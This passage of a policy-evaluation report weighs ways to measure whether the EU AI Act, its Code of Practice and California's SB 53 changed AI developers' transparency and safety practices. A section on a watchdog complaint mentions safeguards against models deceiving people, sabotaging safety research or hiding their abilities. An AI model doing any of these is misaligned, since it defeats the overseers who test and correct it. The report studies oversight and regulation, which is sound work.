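| IBM | Yes | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Yes | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | Yes | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Yes | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Mistral | Yes | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| AI21 Labs | No | 67 to 75 | 66 | −1 to −9 |
| Meta | No | 60 | 31 | −29 |

(The index paper also gives lower 2025 scores for Anthropic and Meta in one passage, 43 and 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the reported changes and the overall average.)

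The estimate depends heavily on which firms a researcher includes:

| Firms included | Signatories' average change | Non-signatories' average change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six on the list of falls | −12.8 | −29 | +16.2 |
| The six without Mistral | −6.75 | −29 | +22.3 |
| The six and AI21 Labs | −12.8 | −15 to −19 | +2.2 to +6.2 |
| All nine | −2.4 | −15 to −19 | +12.6 to +16.6 |
| All nine except Anthropic and Mistral | +5.0 | −15 to −19 | +20 to +24 |

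The last row leaves out the two firms that wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Both are signatories, so the change in reporting probably lowered the signatories' average and therefore the estimate.

The full sample gives almost the same estimate as the six developers, but only because the additional developers offset each other. Adding AI21 Labs removes most of the effect, and adding IBM and Writer restores it.

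The scores mostly describe models and documents from before the Code existed, so this calculation works as a placebo test, like giving a law a false start date. A sound comparison would have found something close to zero, but every version of the estimate is positive. An estimate of 13 to 17 points suggests that signatories and non-signatories were already on different paths, so parallel trends would be a poor assumption for these firms when the next edition appears. Some signatories may have improved their disclosures early because they expected the Act's duties, but the Act would have bound the non-signatories as well.

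In 2024 the two firms that later declined to sign, Meta and AI21 Labs, scored higher on transparency than six of the seven that signed. The seventh, IBM, scored above Meta but below AI21 Labs. The difference in paths therefore doesn't come from less transparent firms declining to sign. Firms that start with high scores can lose more points when the standard rises. Meta's score also fell because the index assessed Llama 2 in 2024, which came with a detailed technical report, and Llama 4 in 2025, for which Meta published none.

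### How small a p-value a few firms can give

A researcher would normally ask how often an estimate as large as +16.2 would arise if signing made no difference. The usual formulas for this work badly with one untreated firm, because nothing shows how much untreated firms vary among themselves. A *permutation test* avoids the formulas. It keeps the six score changes, gives the label "non-signatory" to each firm in turn, and recalculates the estimate each time:

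| Firm labelled as the non-signatory | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Mistral | +25.8 |
| Meta (the real one) | +16.2 |
| OpenAI | −1.8 |
| Google | −11.4 |
| Anthropic | −12.6 |
| Amazon | −16.2 |

The p-value is the share of these estimates that are at least as large as the real one. Two of the six are, so p = 2/6, or about 0.33. If estimates are compared by absolute size, Amazon's −16.2 ties with Meta's figure, and p rises to 3/6.

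The p-value could not have fallen below 1/6, or about 0.17, because there are only six ways to choose one firm out of six, and the real choice is one of them. Even if Meta's score had dropped to zero, making its estimate the largest of the six, p would still have been 1/6. The comparison could not have reached the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance, however large the effect, so a finding of "no significant effect" would reflect the number of firms.

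With *n* firms, *k* of them untreated, the smallest possible p-value is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from *n*. Two untreated firms among nine give a minimum of 1/36, or 0.03, so the nine-firm version could have produced a significant result. But its p-value is between 0.22 and 0.31, because between 8 and 11 of the 36 possible pairs, depending on the exact fall at AI21 Labs, give an estimate at least as large as the real one. Adding untreated firms lowers the minimum far more than adding treated ones. With Meta as the only untreated firm, having 19 signatories instead of five would lower it only to 0.05.

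Even a very small p-value from a permutation test would not rule out selection bias. Shuffling the labels treats every firm as equally likely to have been the one that declined to sign, but firms choose whether to sign. The test can show that the difference is unusual, but not whether signing or the firms' other characteristics caused it.

### Firms on either side of a threshold

A legal threshold looks like a better way to form the groups, because the statute assigns firms to them. Economists call this design *regression discontinuity*. Think of a workplace rule that begins at 50 employees. Companies with 49 and 51 employees are much alike in most respects, so a sudden difference in accident rates at 50 is probably an effect of the rule. The researcher fits a trend on each side of the line and measures the jump where they meet:

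effect at the threshold = predicted value just above − predicted value just below

Comparing developers just above a law's threshold with those just below it requires many developers close to the threshold, an accurate measure of how far each one is from it, and no ability for developers to choose a side. In frontier AI, few developers are close to a threshold, their distance from it is hard to measure accurately, and they can influence which side they fall on.

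Very few developers are close to any of the thresholds. A developer whose successive models use 4 × 10^24, 2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 with no model closer to it than a factor of two. Under SB 53, a developer near the revenue threshold is useful for comparison only if it has already passed the computing threshold.

The transparency scores have a standard deviation of about 24 points, which gives an idea of how many firms a study would need. With three firms on each side, even a simple difference in averages has a standard error of about 20 points (24 × √(2/3)), and an effect would have to be around 55 points out of 100 to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 90 firms on each side. Changes from one year to the next vary nearly as much as the levels, with a standard deviation of about 21 points,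 so comparing changes instead would not reduce the number of firms needed by much.

Few developers publish how much computing they use for training. Of the 13 firms, only IBM and Writer disclosed it for their final training run. AI21 Labs gave a figure for the 2024 index, 6 × 10^23 operations, which is about a seventeenth of the EU threshold, but gave none in 2025. Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most secretive about the models with the highest estimated computing. Researchers would have to rely on outside estimates, and an error of a factor of two would put some models on the wrong side of the threshold. The exceptions and designations that the Act allows would make the EU threshold an even less exact guide to how the law treats a model.

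A developer can also choose which side of the threshold it falls on. One that wanted to avoid the systemic-risk duties could stop training at 9 × 10^24 operations. The group just below the threshold would then contain the firms that most wanted to avoid the law, reintroducing selection bias. The standard check is to look for an unusually large number of firms just below the threshold, which again requires many firms.

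The EU's 10^25 line applies to models, so one provider can have a flagship above it and a smaller model below it. Comparing how the documents for the two models change over time may be more useful than the threshold design itself, because it would hold constant the company's culture, customers and lawyers. The likely problem is spillover, because the same staff write both documents and may reuse the flagship's template for the smaller model. In California, a researcher could follow a growing developer's documents before and after the January when the heavier duties begin to apply to it. This would be a study of one or two firms, but the reason for the change in their legal position would be clear.

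### US and Chinese firms before and after SB 53

SB 53 took effect between two editions of another index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so researchers can compare US and Chinese firms before and after the law. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its index grades companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts review the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each area, and the institute averages their assessments. The previous edition, Winter 2025, came out on 2 December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), a month before SB 53 took effect. The Summer 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. The EU duties were in force on both dates.

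| Firm | Country | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Held |
| OpenAI | US | C+ | C | 2.28 | Fell |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C | 2.01 | Held |
| Meta | US | D | D+ | 1.32 | Rose |
| xAI | US | D | F | 0.65 | Fell |
| Z.ai | China | D | D− | 0.88 | Fell |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | D− | 0.87 | Held |
| DeepSeek | China | D | F | 0.47 | Fell |
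| Mistral | France | Not graded | F | 0.33 | Unknown |

On the American grade-point scale, where a C is worth 2.0, a D 1.0 and each plus or minus about 0.3, the average grade fell by 0.20 for the five US firms and by 0.43 for the three Chinese firms. The difference-in-differences is +0.23, a little less than one step, such as from D to D+. A positive difference is what one would expect if SB 53 had helped. But 20 of the 56 ways to label three of the eight firms as Chinese give a difference at least as large (p = 0.36).

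The letter grades are also imprecise. A C+ can stand for any score from 2.3 up to 2.7. If the Winter edition used the same boundaries as the Summer one, the grades in the table are consistent with any difference from −0.12 to +0.52, so they don't show whether the difference is positive or negative. A serious study should use the numerical scores behind the Winter grades, which would narrow this range.

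The counts of rises and falls are fragile for the same reason. OpenAI's Summer score is 0.02 below the boundary for a C+, and Meta's is 0.02 above the boundary for a D+. If one of the seven reviewers had rated OpenAI a single step higher, its average would have risen by about 0.04, enough to keep its C+. If one had rated Meta a step lower, its grade would not have improved, and the US record would have been one fall and four firms unchanged.

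Changes to the index could also affect the comparison. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the Winter edition and added two to the current harms area, one on how companies respond to major safety incidents and one on military use of their AI. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, and the report describes US firms giving up earlier bans on such uses, so the new indicators may have lowered the US grades more than the Chinese ones. That would hide part of any benefit from SB 53. A researcher could avoid the problem by leaving the current harms area out of both editions.

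A new panel could shift the grades too. Cumming's announcement of the Winter edition quotes two of the Summer reviewers, Stuart Russell and Tegan Maharaj, but doesn't list the panel, so some of the others may have changed. A difference-in-differences would cancel out the effect of a new reviewer who marked every firm down equally, but not of one who was stricter only with firms that have no published safety framework. That reviewer would lower the Chinese grades and make SB 53 look more effective than it was. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't correct for this.

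The Chinese firms aren't a clean comparison group. The Future of Life Institute notes that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published frameworks, and that their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment. A change in Chinese rules between the editions would therefore affect the estimate as much as a change in California's. The AI Act also binds these firms if they place their models on the EU market. The US and Chinese firms have differed in another way since September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside assessment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The next edition will probably reflect both the accord and SB 53.

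The safety frameworks grade would suit the question better than the overall grade, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and doesn't govern military contracts or watermarks. In the Summer edition, the five US firms earned between D and B− for safety frameworks, and the Chinese firms earned D−, D− and F. A researcher would need the Winter grades for the same area to see whether that gap had widened. The institute also found that companies, including leading US ones, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, a change that a count of published frameworks would miss.

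The same grades give a less favorable result for the Code. Among the firms whose signing status Wan and colleagues record, the signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) fell by 0.33 on average, and the non-signatories (Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek) fell by 0.23. The estimated effect of signing is −0.09, or +0.13 if the researcher drops xAI because it signed only part of the Code. Meta had the second-largest fall of the nine firms in the transparency index but was the only firm to rise in the safety index, so a researcher could make the Code look helpful or harmful by choosing the index.

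This comparison is partly circular too, because signing the Code is one of the safety index's 37 indicators. A firm can gain credit for signing without changing anything else, so a study of signatories would have to remove that indicator before comparing scores.

Mistral came last, with an overall score of 0.33, although it is the only EU-based firm in the index and has signed the whole Code. It also had the lowest score of any full signatory in the transparency index. These results are weak evidence that European regulation doesn't work, because Anthropic, at the top of the table, has the same duties in Europe. The index also can't show whether Mistral has improved since the law began, because the Winter edition didn't grade it.

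### Synthetic control

When no single untreated firm resembles the treated one, a researcher can try to build a comparison out of several. This method, *synthetic control*, takes a weighted average of untreated units and picks the weights so that the average matches the treated unit before the law:

estimate = treated unit after the law − (w1 × unit 1 + w2 × unit 2 + …)

The synthetic control method compares a firm covered by a law with a "synthetic firm", a weighted average of firms the law doesn't cover. The weights are chosen to match the covered firm's scores before the law. They can't be negative and must add up to one. Suppose the covered firm scores 40 and then 50 in the two years before the law. Two uncovered firms, P and Q, score 30 and 40, and 60 and 70, respectively. Two thirds of P plus one third of Q gives 40 and 50, an exact match. If P then reaches 45 and Q reaches 72 after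 the law, the synthetic firm scores 54. If the covered firm reaches 60, it has gained six points from the law, provided the match would have continued without the law.

The evaluation of California's tobacco control programme that Cao and Dowd re-examined is a well-known use of the method. That study could draw on many other states and on years of cigarette sales from before the programme. A match over that many years is unlikely to arise by chance, which makes the method credible.

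The nine firms in the transparency index can't provide a usable synthetic control. The only non-signatories are Meta, which scored 60 in 2024, and AI21 Labs, which scored between 67 and 75. No weighted average of the two can fall below 60, but six of the seven signatories scored 56 or less. Only IBM, at 64, can be matched. Matching it on 2024 alone would give a synthetic IBM with a 2025 score of 40 to 51, against a real score of 95. The apparent effect would be 44 to 55 points, from a Code that barely existed when the index team collected the data. The perfect match in 2024 is not evidence that the comparison is sound, because some weighted average of two numbers always equals any number between them.

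Researchers also can't reliably estimate the effect of Meta's refusal to sign by comparing Meta with a weighted average of signatories. Four signatories have scores for all three editions. Meta scored 54 in 2023 and 60 in 2024, higher than any of the four in both years, so no weighted average of their scores can match Meta's. Some versions of the method adjust for a poor match, but the adjustment relies on a model of how scores change, and two earlier scores are barely enough to check that model.

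The AI Safety Index is little better. It has had four editions, three of them before SB 53 took effect, and it covers three Chinese firms that could serve as a comparison group. Their Winter grades were D, D and D−, so they are a suitable comparison only for Meta and xAI, which also got a D. Any weighted average of the Chinese firms' Summer scores falls between 0.47 and 0.88. Meta scored 1.32, well above that range, and xAI scored 0.65, within it. SB 53 probably binds both companies in the same way, so something besides the law would have to explain either Meta's gain or xAI's lack of one.

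## Documents and decisions that can be traced to the law

Some outcomes would hardly exist without the law, so a researcher can attribute them to it without a comparison group. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the AI Office released on 24 July 2025. The template would not exist without the Act, so the counterfactual number of completed templates is zero. If providers have published 80, the law's effect on that indicator is 80.

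This reasoning applies only to the form, not to the information in it. If an open-source project would have disclosed eight facts about its training data without the law, and the template leads it to disclose ten, then the law added the document but only two of the facts in it.

### Process tracing

Most company decisions aren't recorded on an official form. Political scientists study such cases with *process tracing*. They list the steps by which a cause would have produced an outcome, then look for the evidence each step should have left. If a law led a company to adopt a safety document, the steps would be that the law covers the company, someone there plans a response, the company writes a document that fits the legal duty, and staff act on it.

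The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much likelier it is under one explanation than under another:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the law was the cause ÷ chance if something else was)

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that the AI Act caused a document. If 60% of documents written because of the Act cite the relevant article, and 1% of similar documents written for other reasons do, a citation raises the odds to 60 to 1. Its absence lowers them only to about 0.4 to 1 (40% ÷ 99%). Methodologists call evidence like the citation a "smoking gun" because finding it nearly proves the case, though its absence does little to disprove it.

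A "hoop test" checks a condition that must hold if the law caused a document. For example, the company must have written the document after someone proposed the law. Passing this test is weak evidence, since many unrelated documents are also recent, but a finished draft from before the proposal would rule the law out as the cause. The case for the law would also be weaker if board minutes recorded a customer's demand as the reason, or if companies with no such legal duty published the same thing at the same time.

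OpenAI says it publishes training-data summaries to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). It might say this whatever its reasons, because companies gain from looking compliant, but the summaries' prescribed form also suggests that the Act is the reason.

### The training-content summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades these summaries. Its method comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), which breaks the template into 242 questions. For example, whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives a contact are separate questions. An evaluator scores each answer as 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights it by importance. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency grade, and accessibility and comprehension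 make up a usefulness grade.

One person graded each summary, and a second went through the result with them. They recorded no disagreements, but this doesn't show how closely two people grading separately would agree. Blankvoort and colleagues also treated optional fields as mandatory, to reward providers that disclose more. A provider could lose marks while meeting the legal minimum, so a C doesn't by itself show a breach.

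In January 2026 the group looked first for summaries under the Act from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. It found four elsewhere, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. Microsoft had a document for its Phi-4 model that resembled the template, but didn't present it as a summary under the Act.

The count reported in March was still four or five. The ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) lists four providers, all with small or open-source models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) counts five summaries because it includes Microsoft's. Both present the January research, so they probably repeat its counts.

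The number of public summaries then rose quickly. On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries and 20 models that lacked a required one. By 2 December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

The lab had graded 64 of the 80. The leading US developers got mediocre grades for transparency and mostly poor ones for usefulness:

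| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C (seven), C+ (one) | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C+ and C | C |
| Swiss AI Initiative, for comparison | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |

The grades were low because the lab found that most providers name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version they used. Also, no provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for this, and some used wording such as "may use", which leaves it unclear whether the company did so.

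The summaries may also add less information than their number suggests. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, a separate collection made shortly before enforcement began, Maynard singles out the answer on user data as a real disclosure. OpenAI states in its summary for GPT-5.5 that it trained on data from products such as ChatGPT. But OpenAI had already mentioned information that users provide in the safety document for GPT-5, which is quoted in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from the digital policy group Open Future. The template's size bands are new, but the top band covers both Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters.

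The binding duty in the EU's AI Act explains the pattern of filing better than the voluntary Code of Practice does. If the Code were the cause, firms that hadn't signed it should have published nothing. But Meta, DeepSeek and Midjourney, which were all non-signatories at the end of 2025, now have summaries, as does xAI, which declined to sign the transparency chapter.

### Why the count grew

The rise from five summaries to 80 combines the effects of the start of the duty, the approach of enforcement, the release of more models and a more thorough search.

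The start of the duty seems to have influenced small providers more than large ones. In December 2025, four months after the duty began, Open Future found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only short passages about the training data for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models. All three companies had signed the Code.

Enforcement looks more important for the large developers. All six that the Dublin group checked in January had published at least one summary by early August, although the duty hadn't changed. Open Future had suggested that providers were buying time until the Commission could fine them. Slow preparation could also explain the timing, and Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working to understand the requirements. Small teams filled in the template within months, which makes deliberate delay more plausible, but a company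 facing copyright lawsuits has more to check before it publishes. Dated drafts from the AI Office's private talks with providers could show whether the companies were stalling or still preparing.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. According to the Mondaq article, one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor taken part in the informal talks.

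Some Chinese providers may have published summaries in response to those requests. On 7 August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. The lab's December list adds Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Borak reports that some of the requests went to companies in Asia, but a researcher would need the recipients' names and the date of each summary to connect the summaries to the requests.

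To allow for the growing number of models, a researcher can use the share that have summaries instead of the count:

7 August: 39 ÷ (39 + 20) = 66%

2 December: 80 ÷ (80 + 46) = 63%

The count doubled, but the share barely changed. The December figure also includes at least nine of Microsoft's older Phi models, which don't need a summary until 2027. Without them the share is 61%. These shares are rough, because one summary can cover several models and the list of missing models is incomplete. The list contains no Chinese models, although in August the lab named Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei among the companies that had released models without summaries. A more complete list would lower the December share further, and might lower the August one too.

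The search also changed. In *We have a blog!* (July 2026), the lab promised regular updates. In August it reported that it had found by chance some of the pages where Google, Anthropic and Mistral keep their summaries, so some of the 39 may have been online for months. Many models on the December list of missing summaries date from 2025, so the lab was probably also looking further back.

Researchers could reduce this problem by using the date on which a provider published each summary, which web archives can often show, instead of the date on which someone found it. Two teams could also search separately on the same day:

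estimated total = (found by team 1 × found by team 2) ÷ found by both

If one team finds 40 summaries, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, about 50 exist. This estimate assumes that all summaries are equally easy to find, which is doubtful when some are on a company's legal pages and others are next to the model. In *Recommendations*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) propose a central portal for all summaries, which would make the search unnecessary.

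### The cut-off at 2 August 2025

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A researcher could compare models released just before 2 August 2025 with models released just after it. This is a regression discontinuity design that uses release dates instead of firm sizes. Its main advantage is that the same companies appear on both sides of the cutoff, with nearly the same staff and technology.

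Among the largest developers, though, the comparison shows no jump. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-OSS and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. Both models are on the lab's December list of missing summaries. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August, is on neither list. The lab's table also has no summaries for the two companies' models from just before the cut-off, so the estimate is 0 − 0 = 0.

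Maynard attributes the missing summaries to a "timing seam", meaning that most absent providers are waiting for the 2027 deadline. This doesn't fit his own example, Anthropic's Fable 5, a 2026 model. In Anthropic's lists, the Claude models without summaries are numbered 4.1 to 4.6, and the numbered models with summaries start at 4.7. Anthropic's practice therefore changed with models released after February 2026, when it launched Opus 4.6. A study limited to the months around August 2025 would find that the duty had no effect, because the response came later.

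Another problem is that the release date doesn't fully determine which models the duty binds. In January 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether newer models fell under the immediate duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. A provider could argue that its new release is a modified version of an old one. The lab had a similar difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, in which the Luna model has a summary and Sol doesn't. If Sol is built on Luna, it may not need its own. A researcher can adjust for partial coverage:

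effect of the duty = jump in the share with a summary ÷ jump in the share that the duty binds

Suppose 5% of models from July 2025 and 45% of those from August have a summary, and the duty applies to none of the July models and 80% of the August ones. The effect on the models it applies to is then 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 percentage points. Voluntary early filings, such as those for the old Phi models, would reduce the difference between the two months. These filings could still be an effect of the Act, since Microsoft may have prepared them for the 2027 deadline.

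Companies could also time their releases to postpone the duty. The law firm Slaughter and May says a provider must publish the summary no later than the day it places the model on the EU market, so a launch on 1 August 2025 would have gained two extra years. A cluster of releases in late July and a gap in August would suggest such timing. OpenAI released GPT-5 less than a week too late for the extension, which is some evidence against it. The company may have thought the summary was easy to produce, or safe to ignore until enforcement began.

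Comparing the quality of summaries on either side of the date will be complicated after 2027. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider of an older model can leave out information that it can't retrieve without disproportionate effort, as long as it justifies the gap. Summaries for older models could therefore get worse grades because the rules allow them more gaps.

### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

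SB 53 prescribes no template, so a researcher has to look for a company's use of the statute's wording and deadlines. The clearest example is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, first published on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. In section 7.1, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update. Zhu notes that this follows the statute almost word for word. A company writing for its own reasons would be unlikely to choose the same period and term.

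Other parts of the document suggest EU influence. Anthropic's changelog for March 2026 refers to "all four systemic risk categories" and adds risk levels for harmful manipulation, and both terms come from the EU's Code. The Code also requires a changelog with each update, while SB 53 requires only a justification. The Code could therefore explain Anthropic's changelog just as well as Zhu's view that the company went beyond the Californian statute. Anthropic probably wrote the document in response to both laws, and these details help show which law led to each provision.

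Anthropic already had a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, so the laws can explain why it wrote a separate compliance document but not most of the practices in it. At least one commitment became less specific when it moved. The Responsible Scaling Policy had described sampling-based audits of security controls and testing by outside experts recognised in hacking competitions. After the February 2026 revision, the nearest equivalent was a statement in the compliance framework that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. The audits may not have changed, but outsiders now have less to check them against. Anthropic has also withdrawn the first three versions from its portal, so readers can see its list of changes but can't compare the texts.

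Microsoft cited regulation as its reason for reducing the frequency of its framework reviews to at least once every twelve months. The EU's Code sets the same minimum and SB 53 requires yearly reviews, so the explanation is consistent with both. Regulation would also be a convenient excuse, so a researcher would want internal records from before the revision to see whether Microsoft already wanted fewer reviews.

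### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

SB 53 also gives outsiders new grounds to accuse a company of breaking its own rules. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made this accusation against OpenAI in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released that month. OpenAI had classed the model as its first with "high" cybersecurity risk. Its Preparedness Framework, which SB 53 now requires it to follow, calls for models at that level to have safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

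OpenAI replied that it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had found no such autonomy in proxy tests, and internal experts agreed. OpenAI also admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks alone. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so its response isn't evidence for either side.

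The dispute is over whether the framework's condition covers this model. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI broke its own rules and can be fined under SB 53. If OpenAI is right, it committed to less than readers thought, and there is no violation to enforce. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, acknowledged that SB 53 requires little, because a company chooses its own plan and then has to follow it and describe it honestly.

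SB 53 clearly changed what the complaint could lead to, since the law carried no penalty before 2026. OpenAI's spokesperson also named the statute when defending the release. Its effect on the release itself is much less clear. OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in the safety report that came with the model. That statement might reflect legal advice about SB 53 or just an attempt to avoid confusion. It is about equally likely under either explanation, so it provides little evidence that the law affected the release.

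A researcher could also check whether OpenAI later clarified the disputed wording. Zhu's collection runs to late July 2026 and has no version of the Preparedness Framework after 2025, but OpenAI may have clarified the wording in its separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026.

The same watchdog group would have fewer formal options in Europe. The AI Office's general complaints tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on such a model have their own channel, and people with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously. A watchdog group can still publish its findings or send them to the AI Office, as the Dublin lab does. The number of formal complaints would therefore differ between California and the EU even if companies behaved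 the same way in both places.

Showing an effect on safety would require evidence that the complaint, or the fear of one, led OpenAI to add a safeguard, run another test or delay a later model, and that this reduced some risk. The training summaries have an even weaker link to safety, since their main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Anthropic's promised watermark would change the product itself. According to Axios, future Claude models will mark their text to comply with the AI Act. Outsiders will be able to test this once Anthropic releases its planned detection tool, but a watermark does little to prevent an escape or a biological attack.

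The AI Office's files may contain evidence of the missing steps. According to Mondaq, one set of the August requests asked developers about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of released models. Suppose a developer had no outside evaluator for its cyber tests, was asked about this in August, and hired one in October. An email giving the question as the reason would be smoking-gun evidence that the request led to the hiring, and the evaluator's report might show whether the model changed as a result. Neither document would normally be public.

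## Voluntary frameworks and fast capability change as rival explanations

A company email that names the law can show why a document exists, but not how much of the company's safety work would have happened without the law. This is hard to judge for AI because the leading developers had written their own safety frameworks before either law applied, and several loosened them while the laws were coming into force. Their models also improved a great deal between one legal date and the next, and stronger models lead to more tests, safeguards and incidents with or without a law.

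### What developers had already promised

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). More companies followed after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where developers made joint safety commitments, and twelve companies now have a framework.

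In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. All five US developers in the AI Safety Index already had a framework, so SB 53 could not have increased the number of them with one, but scores for the frameworks' contents had plenty of room to rise.

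The resemblance between company practice and the statute is weak evidence that the law had an effect, because the practice came first. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns, but Anthropic had already promised its staff one in its own policy. Finding the channel there in 2026 would not show whether the law had any effect. A new channel at a company whose framework had not mentioned one would be better evidence, though Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may do things that their frameworks leave out.

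### Two opposite errors

In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed Anthropic's letter in support of SB 53. Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow," and that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. A supporter of a bill has a reason to make both claims, since the first makes the law sound easy to comply with and the second makes it sound necessary. But the first suggests that many developers would follow these practices without the law, while the second suggests that they might cut back.

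Suppose the large developers' frameworks contain 100 commitments on topics that SB 53 covers just before it takes effect, and 100 a year later. A researcher who counts all 100 as compliance credits the law with practices that already existed. Another researcher sees no change and concludes that the law did nothing. If competition would have cut the number to 80, that is wrong too:

effect if commitments would have held steady = 100 − 100 = 0

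effect if they would have declined = 100 − 80 = 20

The observed data are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on where voluntary commitments were heading without the law.

### Signs that voluntary commitments were weakening

Stelling and colleagues followed two companies that revised their frameworks in 2025. In February, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some situations. Its August version dropped the testing commitment and said only that xAI "may" notify law enforcement. In September, Google DeepMind replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. Both companies made these changes before Newsom signed SB 53, and neither gave a clear justification.

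The retreat went further in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approach dangerous levels, some of them because competitors might not pause too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that its reviewers share many of its concerns, so they may be quicker than others to see a revision as a retreat. Anthropic, however, announced its change itself.

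Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect:

| Part of the policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic won't train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but a footnote lets it relax them if competitors lack similar ones | Pledge removed |
| Safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons | In place since May 2025 | Kept, whatever competitors do |
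| Protecting model weights from hackers backed by states | Anthropic's own commitment for a later level of capability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Overall risk assessments | One early example, in May 2025 | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model that could replace an entry-level researcher | A model that could compress two years of AI progress into one |

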